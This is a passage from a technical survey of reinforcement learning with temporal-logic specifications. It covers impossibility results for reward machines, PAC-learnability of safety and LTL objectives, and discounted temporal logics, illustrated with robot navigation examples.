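For the two routes, one bit of memory is enough, recording whether the agent has been in a bad state. Littman and colleagues suggest penalizing only the first visit to a bad state. By itself, that changes the condition to r > 0.8p/(1 − p). A large enough penalty now works for every p below 1, but the minimum still depends on p, rising from 0.34 at p = 0.3 to 7.2 at p = 0.9. The dependence disappears if the machine also withholds the goal reward from an agent that has been in a bad state. Even with no penalty, the first route is then worth 0 and the second 0.64(1 − p), so the second is better for every p below 1. Littman and colleagues' own construction has this effect, because a single bad state makes the whole task count as failed.

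### Limits of reward machines

The repair works for every value of p in one small MDP. Alur and colleagues ask whether a similar repair is possible in general. They define an "optimality preserving" translation as one that builds a new specification from the states, actions, labels and formula, without using the transition probabilities. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the new specification must also be optimal for the formula. This definition does not cover errors in the model.

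By their Theorem 1, no reward machine with discounting does this, even for "eventually at the goal". Suppose the delivery robot has to reach a pharmacy. It can take a shortcut, which gets it there immediately with probability p₁ and otherwise strands it permanently, or wait for a lift, which comes with probability q at each step and always takes it to the pharmacy.

If p₁ = 1 and q = 0, the shortcut succeeds and waiting never does, so any correct machine must give the shortcut a higher discounted total, by some margin. Discounting means that nearly all of each total comes from a limited number of early steps. If q becomes positive but is so small that the lift almost certainly doesn't come during those steps, the total for waiting hardly changes. Lowering p₁ slightly below 1 also hardly changes the total for the shortcut. The shortcut therefore still has the higher total, but the robot now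 reaches the pharmacy with probability 1 if it waits and only p₁ if it takes the shortcut.

For example, suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.99 and p₁ = 0.9. The shortcut is worth 0.9. Waiting is worth 0.91 if q is 0.1, 0.50 if q is 0.01, and 0.09 if q is 0.001. Waiting, the right choice, is therefore worth more than the shortcut only if the lift takes fewer than 11 steps on average. At γ = 0.999 the limit is 111 steps. A higher γ allows a slower lift, but for every γ below 1, some lifts are too slow. A larger memory does not help, since the proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire history.

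Alur and colleagues note that the proof also applies to safety rules. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step outside the stairwell, again with γ = 0.99. One action carries a single 10% risk of falling into the stairwell and is safe forever afterwards, while another carries a 0.1% risk at every step. On the scale from 0 to 1, the first is worth 0.901 and the second 0.910, so the planner picks the second. The robot is then certain to fall eventually, although the first action would have given it a 90% chance of never falling. A different γ or a better-designed reward machine would fix this case but fail in another.

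Limit-average rewards can express both kinds of rule exactly (Theorem 2). For "eventually at the goal", a machine with two internal states gives a reward of 0 at each step until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at each step afterwards. The long-run average reward is then 1 if the agent ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the value of every policy equals its probability of success. For a safety rule, the machine gives a reward of 1 at each step until the first violation and 0 afterwards.

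Theorem 3 shows that the method doesn't extend to all of LTL. The formula is *always eventually at the hatch*, and the machine's only input is whether the robot is at the hatch, so the same machine would have to work for every MDP. A natural candidate gives a reward of 1 for each step at the hatch. A robot that is certain to return once every 100 steps satisfies the formula with probability 1 and earns an average of 0.01 per step. Another robot has a 90% chance of settling at the hatch forever and a 10% chance of getting lost. It satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 but earns an average of 0.9 per step, so the candidate ranks the two robots in the wrong order. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) also makes the point that how often the agent collects the reward is not what matters.

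Other candidate machines fail for a similar reason. A correct machine must give a higher average reward for always being at the hatch than for never being there. Because the machine has finitely many internal states, and so finitely many loops, this difference is at least some fixed amount. But a robot that goes to the hatch infinitely often, with long enough absences, earns almost the same average reward as one that never goes. A slightly unreliable way of staying at the hatch therefore earns more than a reliable way of going there rarely. Theorem 3 does not rule out a machine built for one particular set of states and actions, and Alur and colleagues pose that case as their first open problem.

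### Changing the MDP as well

A designer can also change the MDP in which the agent learns. Discounting is equivalent to one such change, in which the run has a fixed chance of ending at every step. Alur and colleagues define a general class of these changes, called step-wise sampling-based reductions. The designer wraps the simulator, or the robot itself, in a program that can store extra information and add new states. At each step of the new MDP, the program either makes a move of its own or takes one step in the original. The probabilities it uses must not depend on the original transition probabilities, which are unknown. A policy for the new MDP then translates into a policy for the original.

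Learning algorithms usually return policies that are only nearly optimal, so the designer wants nearly optimal policies in the new task to translate into nearly optimal ones in the original. A reduction is robust if for every task and every ε > 0 there is an ε′ > 0 such that every ε′-optimal policy of the new task translates into an ε-optimal policy of the original.

Theorem 8 states that no robust step-wise reduction turns safety rules into a robust specification, assuming that the new task always has an optimal policy. The proof uses the robot that can wait in the corridor or dash past the stairwell. Let M be the true model, in which waiting is always safe and every dash is fatal. Let M_δ be the estimate in which both probabilities are wrong by δ and dashing immediately is the only optimal policy. Suppose for contradiction that such a reduction exists.

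1. The reduction does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it wraps M and M_δ in the same program. Each new transition probability is a fixed mixture of old ones, plus a constant, so the two new MDPs are also δ-close.
2. Since the reduction is robust, there is an ε′ such that every ε′-optimal policy of the new version of M translates into one that is within ½ of optimal in M.
3. Since the new specification is robust, for small enough δ every optimal policy of the new version of M_δ is ε′-optimal in the new version of M. By step 2, its translation keeps the robot out of the stairwell in M with probability at least ½.
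4. The same policy is optimal in the new version of M_δ, so its translation is optimal in M_δ. That translation is the immediate dash, which is certain to be fatal in M. This contradicts step 3.

The proof shows that a fragile safety rule stays fragile under any translation of this kind, because two models that are close before the translation are also close after it. The proof doesn't use discounting or rewards.

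The theorem leaves three possibilities. The first is a reduction that may take an unlimited number of original steps for each new step. Alur and colleagues leave this open, but point out that simulating a single new step might then take arbitrarily long. The second is a target that isn't robust, such as limit-average reward. The third is a reduction that preserves exactly optimal policies but not nearly optimal ones.

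For discounted rewards, a variant of the same proof also excludes the last possibility. For each δ = 1/n, the new version of M_δ has an optimal policy that picks a fixed action in each state. There are only finitely many such policies, so one of them is optimal for infinitely many n. Discounted values change continuously with the probabilities, so this policy is also optimal in the new version of M. Its translation would then be optimal in both M and some M_δ, but no policy is optimal in both. A step-wise translation into discounted rewards must therefore use some information about the unknown probabilities.

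### Schemes that need the right setting

Two well-known schemes put that information into a parameter. Both begin with the product of the MDP and a Büchi automaton, in which some states are accepting. A run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often. The automaton may have a nondeterministic choice of when its final phase begins, and the schemes make that choice an extra action for the agent. Hahn and colleagues showed that the simplest approach, a fixed discounted reward at every accepting state, doesn't always preserve optimality.

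Alur and colleagues describe a scheme by Hahn and colleagues in which the designer adds a final state to the product. After each visit to an accepting state, the process moves to the final state with probability 1 − λ, and the agent must maximise its probability of reaching that state. A run with infinitely many accepting visits reaches it with probability 1, and a run with k visits reaches it with probability 1 − λᵏ. If λ is close to 1, a run with only a few accepting visits is therefore unlikely to reach it.

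How close λ has to be depends on the environment. Let the formula be *always eventually at the hatch*, and suppose that the long route now lies behind a door. The first time the robot uses the door, it jams with probability 0.2 and traps the robot for good. The long route then satisfies the formula with probability 0.8, and the scheme also gives it a value of 0.8. On the short route, each attempt reaches the hatch with probability 0.9 and ends in a fall with probability f. The robot eventually falls, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. But it visits the hatch many times first, and the scheme gives it the value

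0.9(1 − λ) / (0.9(1 − λ) + f).

| Risk of a fall per attempt | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 | λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.818 | 0.310 | 0.043 | 0.004 |
| 0.0002 | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.818 | 0.310 |
| 0.000002 | 0.99998 | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.978 |

The planner chooses correctly only when the value is below 0.8, which requires 1 − λ to be less than about 4.4 times the risk f. With λ = 0.99, it chooses correctly at a risk of 0.02 and wrongly at 0.0002. An owner who knows that any nonzero risk of a fall is at least 0.001 can guarantee the right route by choosing a λ above 0.9956. Without a known lower bound on the risk, no value of λ guarantees the right route. Alur and colleagues report that in practice people pick a large default.

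*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar result with discounted rewards. Each accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and uses the discount factor γ_B. All other states give no reward and use a discount factor γ much closer to 1. As both factors approach 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − γ_B, the value of each policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula.

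They discount the other states because Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the values of actions without building a model, can otherwise settle on wrong values. For instance, if every value starts at 1, it may never lower any of them. With both discount factors below 1, it can settle only on the correct values.

Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that if γ is above some threshold, every policy that is optimal for the rewards is optimal for the formula. They set the threshold so that each policy's value differs from its satisfaction probability by less than half the smallest gap between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies. Calculating that gap requires the transition probabilities.

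In their experiments they set γ_B to 0.99 and γ to 0.99999, and trained simulated robots on a small grid for 100,000 episodes. In one task the robot had to reach a safe square and stay there without touching an unsafe one. It learned to take a path that succeeds with probability 1 instead of the shortest path, which carried a 20% risk. In the other task it had to go back and forth between a baby and a charger, and fetch an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for this formula had 47 states and the product had 940, and the robot again learned a suitable policy. These are good results for rules that would be awkward to write as rewards by hand. But the robots moved as intended with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1, so the experiments didn't test the settings on rare hazards. In the example with the door, with γ_B = 0.99, the robot would take the short route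 if the risk of a fall were 0.0002.

For the rule "always stay out of the stairwell", every state outside the stairwell is accepting, so the robot receives a constant reward for each safe step, with discount factor γ_B. This is the objective from the section on discounting, and it has the same trade-off. Raising γ_B makes the reward match the rule more closely but also makes it more sensitive to errors.

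*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a 2026 thesis, lets the reward at accepting states vary with a counter to guide the agent. According to the thesis, guarantees for continuous states and actions are still an open problem.

### An exact translation to average rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) solves the first open problem of Alur and colleagues. It translates every LTL formula into a reward machine with limit-average rewards, without using the transition probabilities or a parameter that depends on them. This result doesn't contradict Theorem 3, because the translation builds each machine for a given set of states and actions.

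They first show that the memory is necessary. A car can wait at home or drive to a petrol station and back, and its task is to visit the station exactly once. It succeeds by making one trip and then waiting forever. Without memory, this earns the same long-run average reward as never making the trip, so no ordinary reward function can distinguish the two.

Their construction is easier to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible. In the product of the MDP and an automaton for the formula, she looks for sets of states where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula. A reward of 1 for every step in such a set isn't enough, because the agent can stay in the set without satisfying the formula. If the task is to keep returning to the hatch forever, for example, the set may contain the corridor and the hatch, and a robot that parks in the corridor would still get the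 reward. So the designer fixes one action for each state in the set, such that an agent following these actions satisfies the formula. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows them, and 0 forever after it deviates.

Each run then has a long-run average reward of either 1 or 0, and except in cases of probability zero, a run with an average of 1 satisfies the formula. Any policy can switch to the fixed actions when it reaches one of these sets, which makes its average reward at least as high as its original probability of satisfying the formula. Maximising the average reward therefore maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The machine needs only one more internal state than the automaton.

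If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record those that have occurred. Its internal state consists of the automaton's state, the set of transitions seen so far, and a flag showing whether the agent has deviated. The machine computes the sets and the fixed actions as if the recorded transitions were the only possible ones. When a new transition occurs, the machine adds it to the record and resets the flag.

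The record can be badly wrong at first. If a robot has a small chance of falling while it waits, the machine rewards it for waiting as though that were safe, until the first fall. This early error doesn't affect the long-run average, because an agent that follows the fixed actions forever tries each of them infinitely often and so, with probability 1, eventually sees every outcome they can have. If the record still shows a set that the agent can't leave after that, then the agent can't in fact leave it. The machine never has to estimate transition probabilities.

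This record makes the machine very large. With three states, two actions and a two-state automaton, there are 36 conceivable transitions, which give 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible records. The machine's size grows exponentially with the number of conceivable transitions. If the support is known, the machine is only about as large as the automaton.

Le and colleagues also solve the fourth open problem of Alur and colleagues. They show that an algorithm can learn optimal policies for LTL in the limit, but they give no bound on how long this takes. Palasamudram and colleagues object that the work has no implementation and gives no insight into when the optimal policy emerges. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, a 2025 paper, also studies learning with average rewards, for tasks that never end.

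The reduction is robust in the sense of Theorem 8 with ε′ = ε, so a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best probability of satisfying the formula. The theorem still holds because limit-average reward is not a robust specification. Translating the formula into a reward therefore adds no error, but it does not protect against a wrong model. For example, with the estimate M_δ from the proof of Theorem 8, the robot still dashes into the stairwell.

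The remedies for average rewards from the earlier section don't help here. The guarantee for choosing by bias holds when the best long-run average is the same from every state. But for a safety rule, the best average in the product is 0 from any state where the agent has already broken the rule, and usually higher from the others. Even if hospital staff rescue every fallen robot, the machine that tracks the rule never returns to its state before the fall.

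## Learning safety rules from samples

When a slightly wrong model leads to a bad policy, collecting more data fixes the problem if the objective is discounted reward. We can use the simulation lemma and Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples are enough. For a safety rule, however, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every environment.

The usual guarantee for a learner is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. In Alur and colleagues' version, the learner is given the states, the actions and the formula, but not the transition probabilities. It can take a step in the environment or return to the initial state, and after each step it outputs a policy. The learner is PAC if, with probability at least 1 − α, at most N of the policies it ever outputs fall short of the optimum by more than ε. N may depend on the number of states and actions, the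 size of the formula, ε and α, but not on the transition probabilities, because nobody knows them beforehand.

### Two models that produce the same data

Alur and colleagues prove in Theorem 9 that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. The proof uses a variant of the two-action example. Suppose a robot can stay in the corridor or move to a charging room, from which it can't return. The rule is that it must never fall through the floor. In model A, the corridor floor never gives way, and the charging room floor gives way with probability δ per step. In model B, it is the other way round.

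For ε below ½, no policy is within ε of optimal in both models. In A, the best policy stays in the corridor forever and scores 1. For a policy to score within ε of that, as long as the floor holds, it must stay in the corridor forever with probability at least 1 − ε. But in B, a robot that stays there forever is certain to fall, so the same policy scores at most ε, whereas moving to the charging room at once scores 1.

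Suppose a PAC learner exists, with N = 1,000 for this ε and α = 0.1. Consider the first 2N + 1 = 2,001 policies it outputs. In A, with probability at least 0.9, at most 1,000 of them are bad, so most are good for A. Likewise, in B, most are good for B with probability at least 0.9.

If δ is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, the chance that no floor gives way in 2,001 steps is at least 0.9 in either model. When no floor gives way, the learner gets the same observations as in a third model, where both floors are sound. So with probability at least 0.8, no floor gives way during a run in A and the learner outputs mostly policies that are good for A. Such a run is at least as likely in the third model, so the learner must also output mostly policies that are good for A there with probability at least 0.8. By the same argument, it must output mostly policies that are good for B there with probability at least 0.8.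 It can't do both in one run, and the two probabilities add up to more than 1, so no such learner exists.

A larger N doesn't help, because δ in the proof depends on N. With N = 1,000,000, a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ has the same effect. The theorem extends to limit-average rewards, which can express safety rules exactly. Alur and colleagues say a modified proof also covers "eventually" formulas.

### Which formulas a learner can handle

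At about the same time, Yang and colleagues settled the question for all of LTL by proving that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. They call a formula finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. For example, "The tray stays locked for 100 steps" is finitary.

The proof that other formulas aren't learnable begins with a robot in a waiting area that has two doors. Each time the robot tries a door, it stays where it is with probability 1 − p. Otherwise one door leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Until it has got through a door once, it can only guess, and in at least one of the two possible arrangements it guesses wrong at least half the time. The chance of n tries without getting through is (1 − p)ⁿ. To fail with probability at most α in both arrangements,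 the robot therefore needs

n ≥ ln(2α) / ln(1 − p).

For α = 0.05, the bound is about 2,300 tries at p = 0.001 and 2.3 million at p = 10⁻⁶. If p can be any positive number, the number of tries needed has no upper limit. The bound holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

To extend this from "eventually at the goal" to other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for runs they call uncommittable. Such a run ends in a repeating cycle, but after any number of repetitions, a different continuation could still change whether the run satisfies the formula. A robot that stays out of the stairwell forever satisfies "always not in the stairwell", but it could violate the formula at any time by falling in. A robot that keeps returning to the hatch forever satisfies "always eventually at the hatch", but after any number of trips it could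 park in the corridor permanently. For "eventually at the hatch", the uncommittable run violates the formula, because a robot that has waited for a million steps can still go to the hatch.

Every formula that isn't finitary has an uncommittable run. The proof labels the waiting area with the cycle of that run. It puts a continuation that satisfies the formula behind one door and a continuation that violates it behind the other. Choosing the right door is then the same problem as before, with the same lower bound.

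Finitary formulas are learnable because they convert into finite-horizon rewards, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published LTL learners, including the one by Bozkurt and colleagues, on the two-door problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of optimal rose from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. The smaller p was, the more samples it took to reach 90%. They found the same pattern in an environment adapted from an earlier case study. The algorithms work with enough samples, but an owner who doesn't know p can't tell how likely her robot's policy is to be near-optimal.

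### Objectives that barely depend on the distant future

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, whether it uses rewards or logic. An objective here assigns a number to each infinite run. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps get values within ε of each other.

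The proof cuts off each run after H steps and scores it as if it continued in some fixed, arbitrary way. This changes the value of every policy by at most ε, so a policy within ε of optimal for the shortened task is within 3ε of optimal for the original. (The paper gives 2ε, but the difference doesn't affect the theorem.) The shortened task has a finite horizon, so a known algorithm can learn it.

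Discounted rewards are uniformly continuous. On a scale from 0 to 1, the values of two runs that agree for H steps differ by at most γᴴ, which is below 0.01 after 44 steps at γ = 0.9. The formula "always not in the stairwell" is not uniformly continuous, because for every H, a run that first falls into the stairwell at step H + 1 scores 0, while a run that matches it through step H but never falls scores 1. An LTL formula's value is always 0 or 1, so two values less than 1 apart must be equal. Such a formula is therefore uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary, and the later theorem agrees with the earlier one.

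Under a second theorem, an objective is PAC-learnable with a bounded amount of computation, as well as a bounded number of samples, if a program can approximate the value of a run to any accuracy by reading enough of it. Yang and colleagues use this to show that three kinds of objective are PAC-learnable: discounted reward machines, the rewards with two discount factors that Bozkurt and colleagues derive from LTL formulas, and a discounted relative of LTL by Littman and colleagues.

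The guarantee for Bozkurt's scheme applies to the discounted objective, with whatever discount factors the designer has picked, and not to the formula. In the previous section, a discount factor of 0.99 made the short route look better than the long one when each attempt carried a fall risk of 0.0002. A PAC learner for that objective would, with high probability, learn to take the short route.

The sample bound can also be enormous. The general proof treats every possible history as a separate state, and with three states, two actions and a horizon of 44 steps there are about 10³⁴ histories. Yang and colleagues require only that the bound be finite, because they want to distinguish objectives that can be learned from those that can't. For discounted rewards, other algorithms need far fewer samples. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although they conjecture that it covers most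 PAC-learnable objectives in the literature.

### What the owner can tell the learner

The impossibility proofs rely on risks that can be arbitrarily small, so an owner who can rule out very small risks can get a guarantee.

The simplest such information is a lower bound on p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability. Suppose the owner knows that p_min is at least 0.001. Then any possible outcome of an action has at most a 1% chance of never appearing in 4,603 trials of that action. With enough trials, the learner can therefore find the support, and once the support is right, small errors in the probabilities have small effects. The algorithms of Brázdil and colleagues (2014) and of Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) rely on such a bound.

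If the owner is wrong about p_min, the guarantee no longer holds, and the error probably won't show up in the data. If the true risk of a fall is one in a million, 4,603 trials have less than a 0.5% chance of including one, and if they include none, the learner treats a fall as impossible.

Knowing the support isn't enough to bound the number of samples in advance. In the two-door problem, suppose each door, when it opens, leads to the goal nine times in ten and to the dead end otherwise, or the reverse. The possible transitions are then the same in both arrangements, but the learner still has to wait about 1/p tries for its first evidence. An algorithm by Fu and Topcu (2014) requires the support, and Yang and colleagues point out that its guarantee also depends on how long the process takes to settle into a steady state.

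*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) bases its guarantee on the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, a process eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which it keeps visiting every state. T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the process has visited every state of such a set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all policies that pick a fixed action in each state. T steps of a run are therefore most likely enough to identify the set where it will stay forever.

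For the two floors, knowing T has the same effect as knowing p_min. At ε = 0.05, a floor that gives way with probability δ per step takes about 3/δ steps to do so with 95% probability. An owner who guarantees T = 1,000 is therefore claiming that each floor either never gives way or does so with a probability of at least 0.003 per step, and the learner only has to tell those two cases apart.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, keeps a count for each action in each state, and regards the action as known after k trials. In its model, every unknown action leads straight to a state where the formula is satisfied forever. This optimism makes the planner seek out actions it hasn't tried enough. The algorithm computes the best policy in the model, follows it for T steps from the start, updates the counts and repeats. It stops when every action that could matter within T steps is known. (For a real robot the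 optimism is alarming, since the learner will try a fatal action many times. The method assumes that it can always start again.)

With n states, k is large enough to estimate each probability to within ε/(nT). Over T steps, a run in the model then differs from a run in the environment with probability at most about ε. Counting never adds a transition that the environment lacks, so any set of states that is closed in the environment is also closed in the model. Perez and colleagues conclude that the value of every fixed-action policy in the model is within 3ε of its value in the environment, and that the returned policy is within 6ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − α.

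For the delivery robot with its two routes, T is about 285 steps at ε = 0.05, because the short route takes that long to end in a fall with 95% probability. The formula for k then asks for about 800 million trials of each action, to guarantee a loss of at most 0.3 with 95% confidence. An owner who doesn't know T can bound it using p_min:

T ≤ 2n × ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_minⁿ).

With n = 3 and p_min = 0.02, this gives 2.8 million steps instead of 285, and k rises to about 8 × 10¹⁶.

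In practice the algorithm typically needs a much smaller k than the formula gives. Perez and colleagues tested it on a small grid where the robot had to keep visiting two squares and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, with a T of 19, so the formula gives a k of about 71 million. The program took around 40 minutes, and every run they observed ended with an optimal policy, although the guarantee allowed a loss of 0.3. On a chain of eight states, they varied k, with 20 runs for each value, and found that a small k was typically enough. But both examples have short recurrence times, so they provide little evidence about rare hazards.

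For "eventually" formulas, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) instead obtain PAC guarantees from the expected conditional distance, roughly the average number of steps to the goal in the runs that reach it. Palasamudram and colleagues list this distance, along with p_min and mixing times, as a quantity that a learner in an unknown environment doesn't normally have.

An owner without such knowledge can also accept a weaker guarantee. According to Yang and colleagues, the algorithm by Ashok and colleagues can run for a set time and then return a policy and the best ε it can prove. That ε may be 1, in which case the owner knows that the policy has no guarantee.

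### Guessing the smallest probability

A learner that doesn't know p_min can start with a guess and lower it as learning continues. At ICML 2026, Palasamudram and colleagues presented an algorithm that does this for "eventually" formulas. This is enough for all of LTL because, as explained earlier, every LTL formula reduces to an "eventually" formula in the product.

The algorithm works in stages. At stage k it sets the guess for p_min, the tolerance ε and the allowed failure probability all to 1/2ᵏ. It then does the following:

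1. It simulates many runs and adds the observed transitions to its counts. Some of the actions are random, so that it keeps exploring. A run ends when it reaches the goal or seems to be stuck in a loop.
2. From the counts, it takes a cautious low estimate of each transition probability. The estimates for an action add up to less than 1, and the rest is probability that the learner can't yet assign.
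3. It computes two bounds on the chance of success from each state. The lower bound treats the unassigned probability as failure and the upper bound treats it as success.
4. It outputs a policy based on the upper bounds.

Loops need special treatment in step 3. If the robot can go back and forth between two rooms forever, the upper bound for each room can stay at 1 just because the bound for the other one is 1. So the algorithm merges the rooms into a single state, and gives no credit for moves that stay inside it unless it contains the goal. To be confident that those moves can't lead out of the loop, it uses the guess, and requires enough trials to rule out an exit with a probability of 1/2ᵏ or more.

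Once the guess is at or below the true p_min, enough simulations make the policy of stage k ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Only finitely many policies pick a fixed action in each state, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. When ε falls below this gap, an ε-optimal policy of this kind must be optimal. From then on, stage k fails to produce an optimal policy with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and the algorithm outputs only optimal policies after some finite stage.

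In the example from the previous section, a shortcut to the pharmacy works with probability 0.9, and a lift comes with probability q at each step. Waiting for the lift is better by 0.1, so ε is small enough from stage 4. If q is one in a million, the guess is small enough only from stage 20. Before that, the learner may conclude that the lift never comes and choose the shortcut.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* had already used average rewards to show that learning in the limit is possible. The values of its policies approach the optimum, whereas the policies here are themselves optimal from some stage on. Palasamudram and colleagues also bound the gap between the best policy and the next best, in terms of the numbers of states and actions and the denominators of the probabilities. For three states, two actions and probabilities in fiftieths, the bound is about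 1.6 × 10⁻²⁶, and ε first becomes that small at stage 86. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a single probability that accurately would take over 10⁵⁰ samples, so the bound proves that the stage exists but is no use for predicting when learning will reach it in practice.

The experimental results look much better. Palasamudram and colleagues ran a modified version on nine models from a standard collection of verification benchmarks, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours on one processor core. The policies' success probability settled by a median of stage 2 and a mean of stage 2.3. In the Dining Philosophers benchmark, where the best policy succeeds with probability 1, the policy was right from stage 2, but the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

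At stage 2 the guess for p_min is ¼. This crude guess was usually enough, which suggests that the right choice in these benchmarks seldom depended on a rare transition. In one of them, Zeroconf, every policy is optimal because the best achievable probability is 0. The results show that the method can find good policies quickly in standard problems, but not how well it works when the right choice depends on a one-in-a-million event, such as the lift working or the floor giving way.

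### When to stop learning

The stage after which every policy is optimal depends on p_min and on the gap between policies. The learner knows neither, and it gets no signal when it reaches that stage. A policy that has stayed the same for ten stages may be optimal, or it may change at the eleventh because a rare transition has finally occurred.

The example of the two floors shows that a better algorithm can't remove this uncertainty. Suppose a learner always stops eventually and, in any environment, stops with a near-optimal policy at least 90% of the time. Where both floors are sound, it will almost certainly have stopped within some number of steps K. If δ is small enough, no floor is likely to give way within K steps in models A and B either, so the learner stops with the same policies in all three models. But no policy is near-optimal in both A and B, so the learner must miss the 90%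 requirement in at least one of them. A learner that is right in the limit therefore has to keep revising its choice for as long as it runs.

The owner still has to deploy a policy. If the upper and lower bounds have met by stage 16, she can say that the policy is very probably near-optimal, provided that no transition has a probability below 1/65,536. She is still relying on the p_min assumption, but she now knows the value it requires and can ask whether that value is plausible for her building.

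Other guarantees are based on regret, which is the total shortfall, over all attempts so far, compared with using the best policy from the start. A learner is regret-free if its average shortfall per attempt tends to zero. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025) developed a regret-free algorithm for LTL specifications. Palasamudram and colleagues consider this kind of guarantee much weaker than theirs, because it allows infinitely many bad policies. For example, a learner that uses a fatal policy on attempts 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is regret-free. It fails 1,000 times in the first million attempts, and its failures become rarer but never stop.

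That is a serious weakness for a robot that must never fall. But a regret bound with an explicit rate caps the expected losses after a given number of attempts, and a guarantee about the limit doesn't. The algorithm with the stronger guarantee could fail on each of the first million attempts and still satisfy that guarantee.

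## Temporal logics with discounting built in

An owner who can't put a lower bound on p_min can still get a guarantee by changing the logic. Discounting makes reward objectives tolerant of model error, and several researchers have built it into the temporal operators, so that what happens at step 1,000 affects a formula's value less than what happens at step 1.

The idea comes from hardware and software verification. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) argued in *Discounting the future in systems theory* that in a system that never terminates, a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. In their theory, small changes to a system cause only small changes in its discounted properties. In *Model checking discounted temporal properties*, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2004) called ordinary temporal logic "fragile" because a small change in the model can reverse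 the truth value of a specification. To remedy this, they proposed a discounted version of CTL, a relative of LTL for branching futures.

### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning with geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator has a parameter μ and expires with probability 1 − μ at every step. "Always good" means that the state stays good until the operator expires, and "eventually at the hatch" means that the robot reaches the hatch before the operator expires.

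In the two-action example, suppose the agent repeats an action that fails with probability δ per step, and let V be the probability that it satisfies "always good". With probability 1 − μ the operator expires while the state is still good, which counts as success. Otherwise the evaluation continues, and the agent is still in the good state with probability 1 − δ. So

V = (1 − μ) + μ(1 − δ)V, which gives V = (1 − μ) / (1 − μ + μδ).

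At μ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, V is 0.917. The paper's formula gives 0.909 because it omits the factor μ in front of the failure probability. The paper also gives 1/(1 − μ)², or 100 here, as the maximum change in V per unit of error in δ, but the correct maximum is μ/(1 − μ), or 9. Neither mistake affects the main point that the value no longer jumps at δ = 0.

With μ in place of γ, this equals the discounted value of a reward of 1 per good step, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a safety rule alone, geometric LTL therefore offers nothing beyond a discounted reward. It is more useful for tasks with several parts. Littman and colleagues translate each formula into a small MDP that tracks progress and expiry, and combine it with the environment. One of their tasks is to reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then go to a green cell. On a grid of 25 cells, the combined MDP has 98 states.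 Where a blue barrier separates red from green, the optimal policy goes around the barrier to reach red and then straight through it to green, because the ban on blue ends once the agent reaches red.

In their 2023 paper on discounted LTL, Alur and colleagues object that the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL is unclear. The construction for "always φ" begins a new check of φ only when the previous check has ended. Suppose a robot must drive slowly for a while whenever it passes the stairs. If it passes them again during the slow period, the second pass doesn't start a new slow period. In ordinary LTL it would, because φ has to hold from every step.

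### Values instead of truth

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, discount without random expiry. They measure how well a system satisfies a formula, so a system that answers requests quickly scores higher than one that answers late. A formula's value on a run is between 0 and 1. For systems without probabilities, they take the worst run and show how to decide whether its value reaches a given threshold. With exponential discounting, this is no harder than checking an ordinary LTL formula. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) extends the approach to several agents.

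Alur and colleagues adapted the logic to MDPs. In their version, every temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1, and the values are as follows:

- A simple statement has the value 1 if it is true at the current step and 0 otherwise.
- "Not φ" has the value 1 minus that of φ. "Or" takes the larger of two values and "and" the smaller.
- "Next φ" has λ times the value of φ from the next step.
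- "φ until ψ" considers each step i at which ψ might come true. It takes the smallest of λⁱ times the value of ψ from step i and λʲ times the value of φ from each earlier step j. The result is the highest such number over all i.

The other operators follow from these. "Eventually at the hatch" has the value λⁿ if the robot first arrives at step n, and 0 if it never does. "Always not in the stairwell" has the value 1 − λⁿ if the robot first falls at step n, and 1 if it never falls. A policy's value is the expected value over its runs. For a single "always", this value agrees with geometric LTL when μ = λ.

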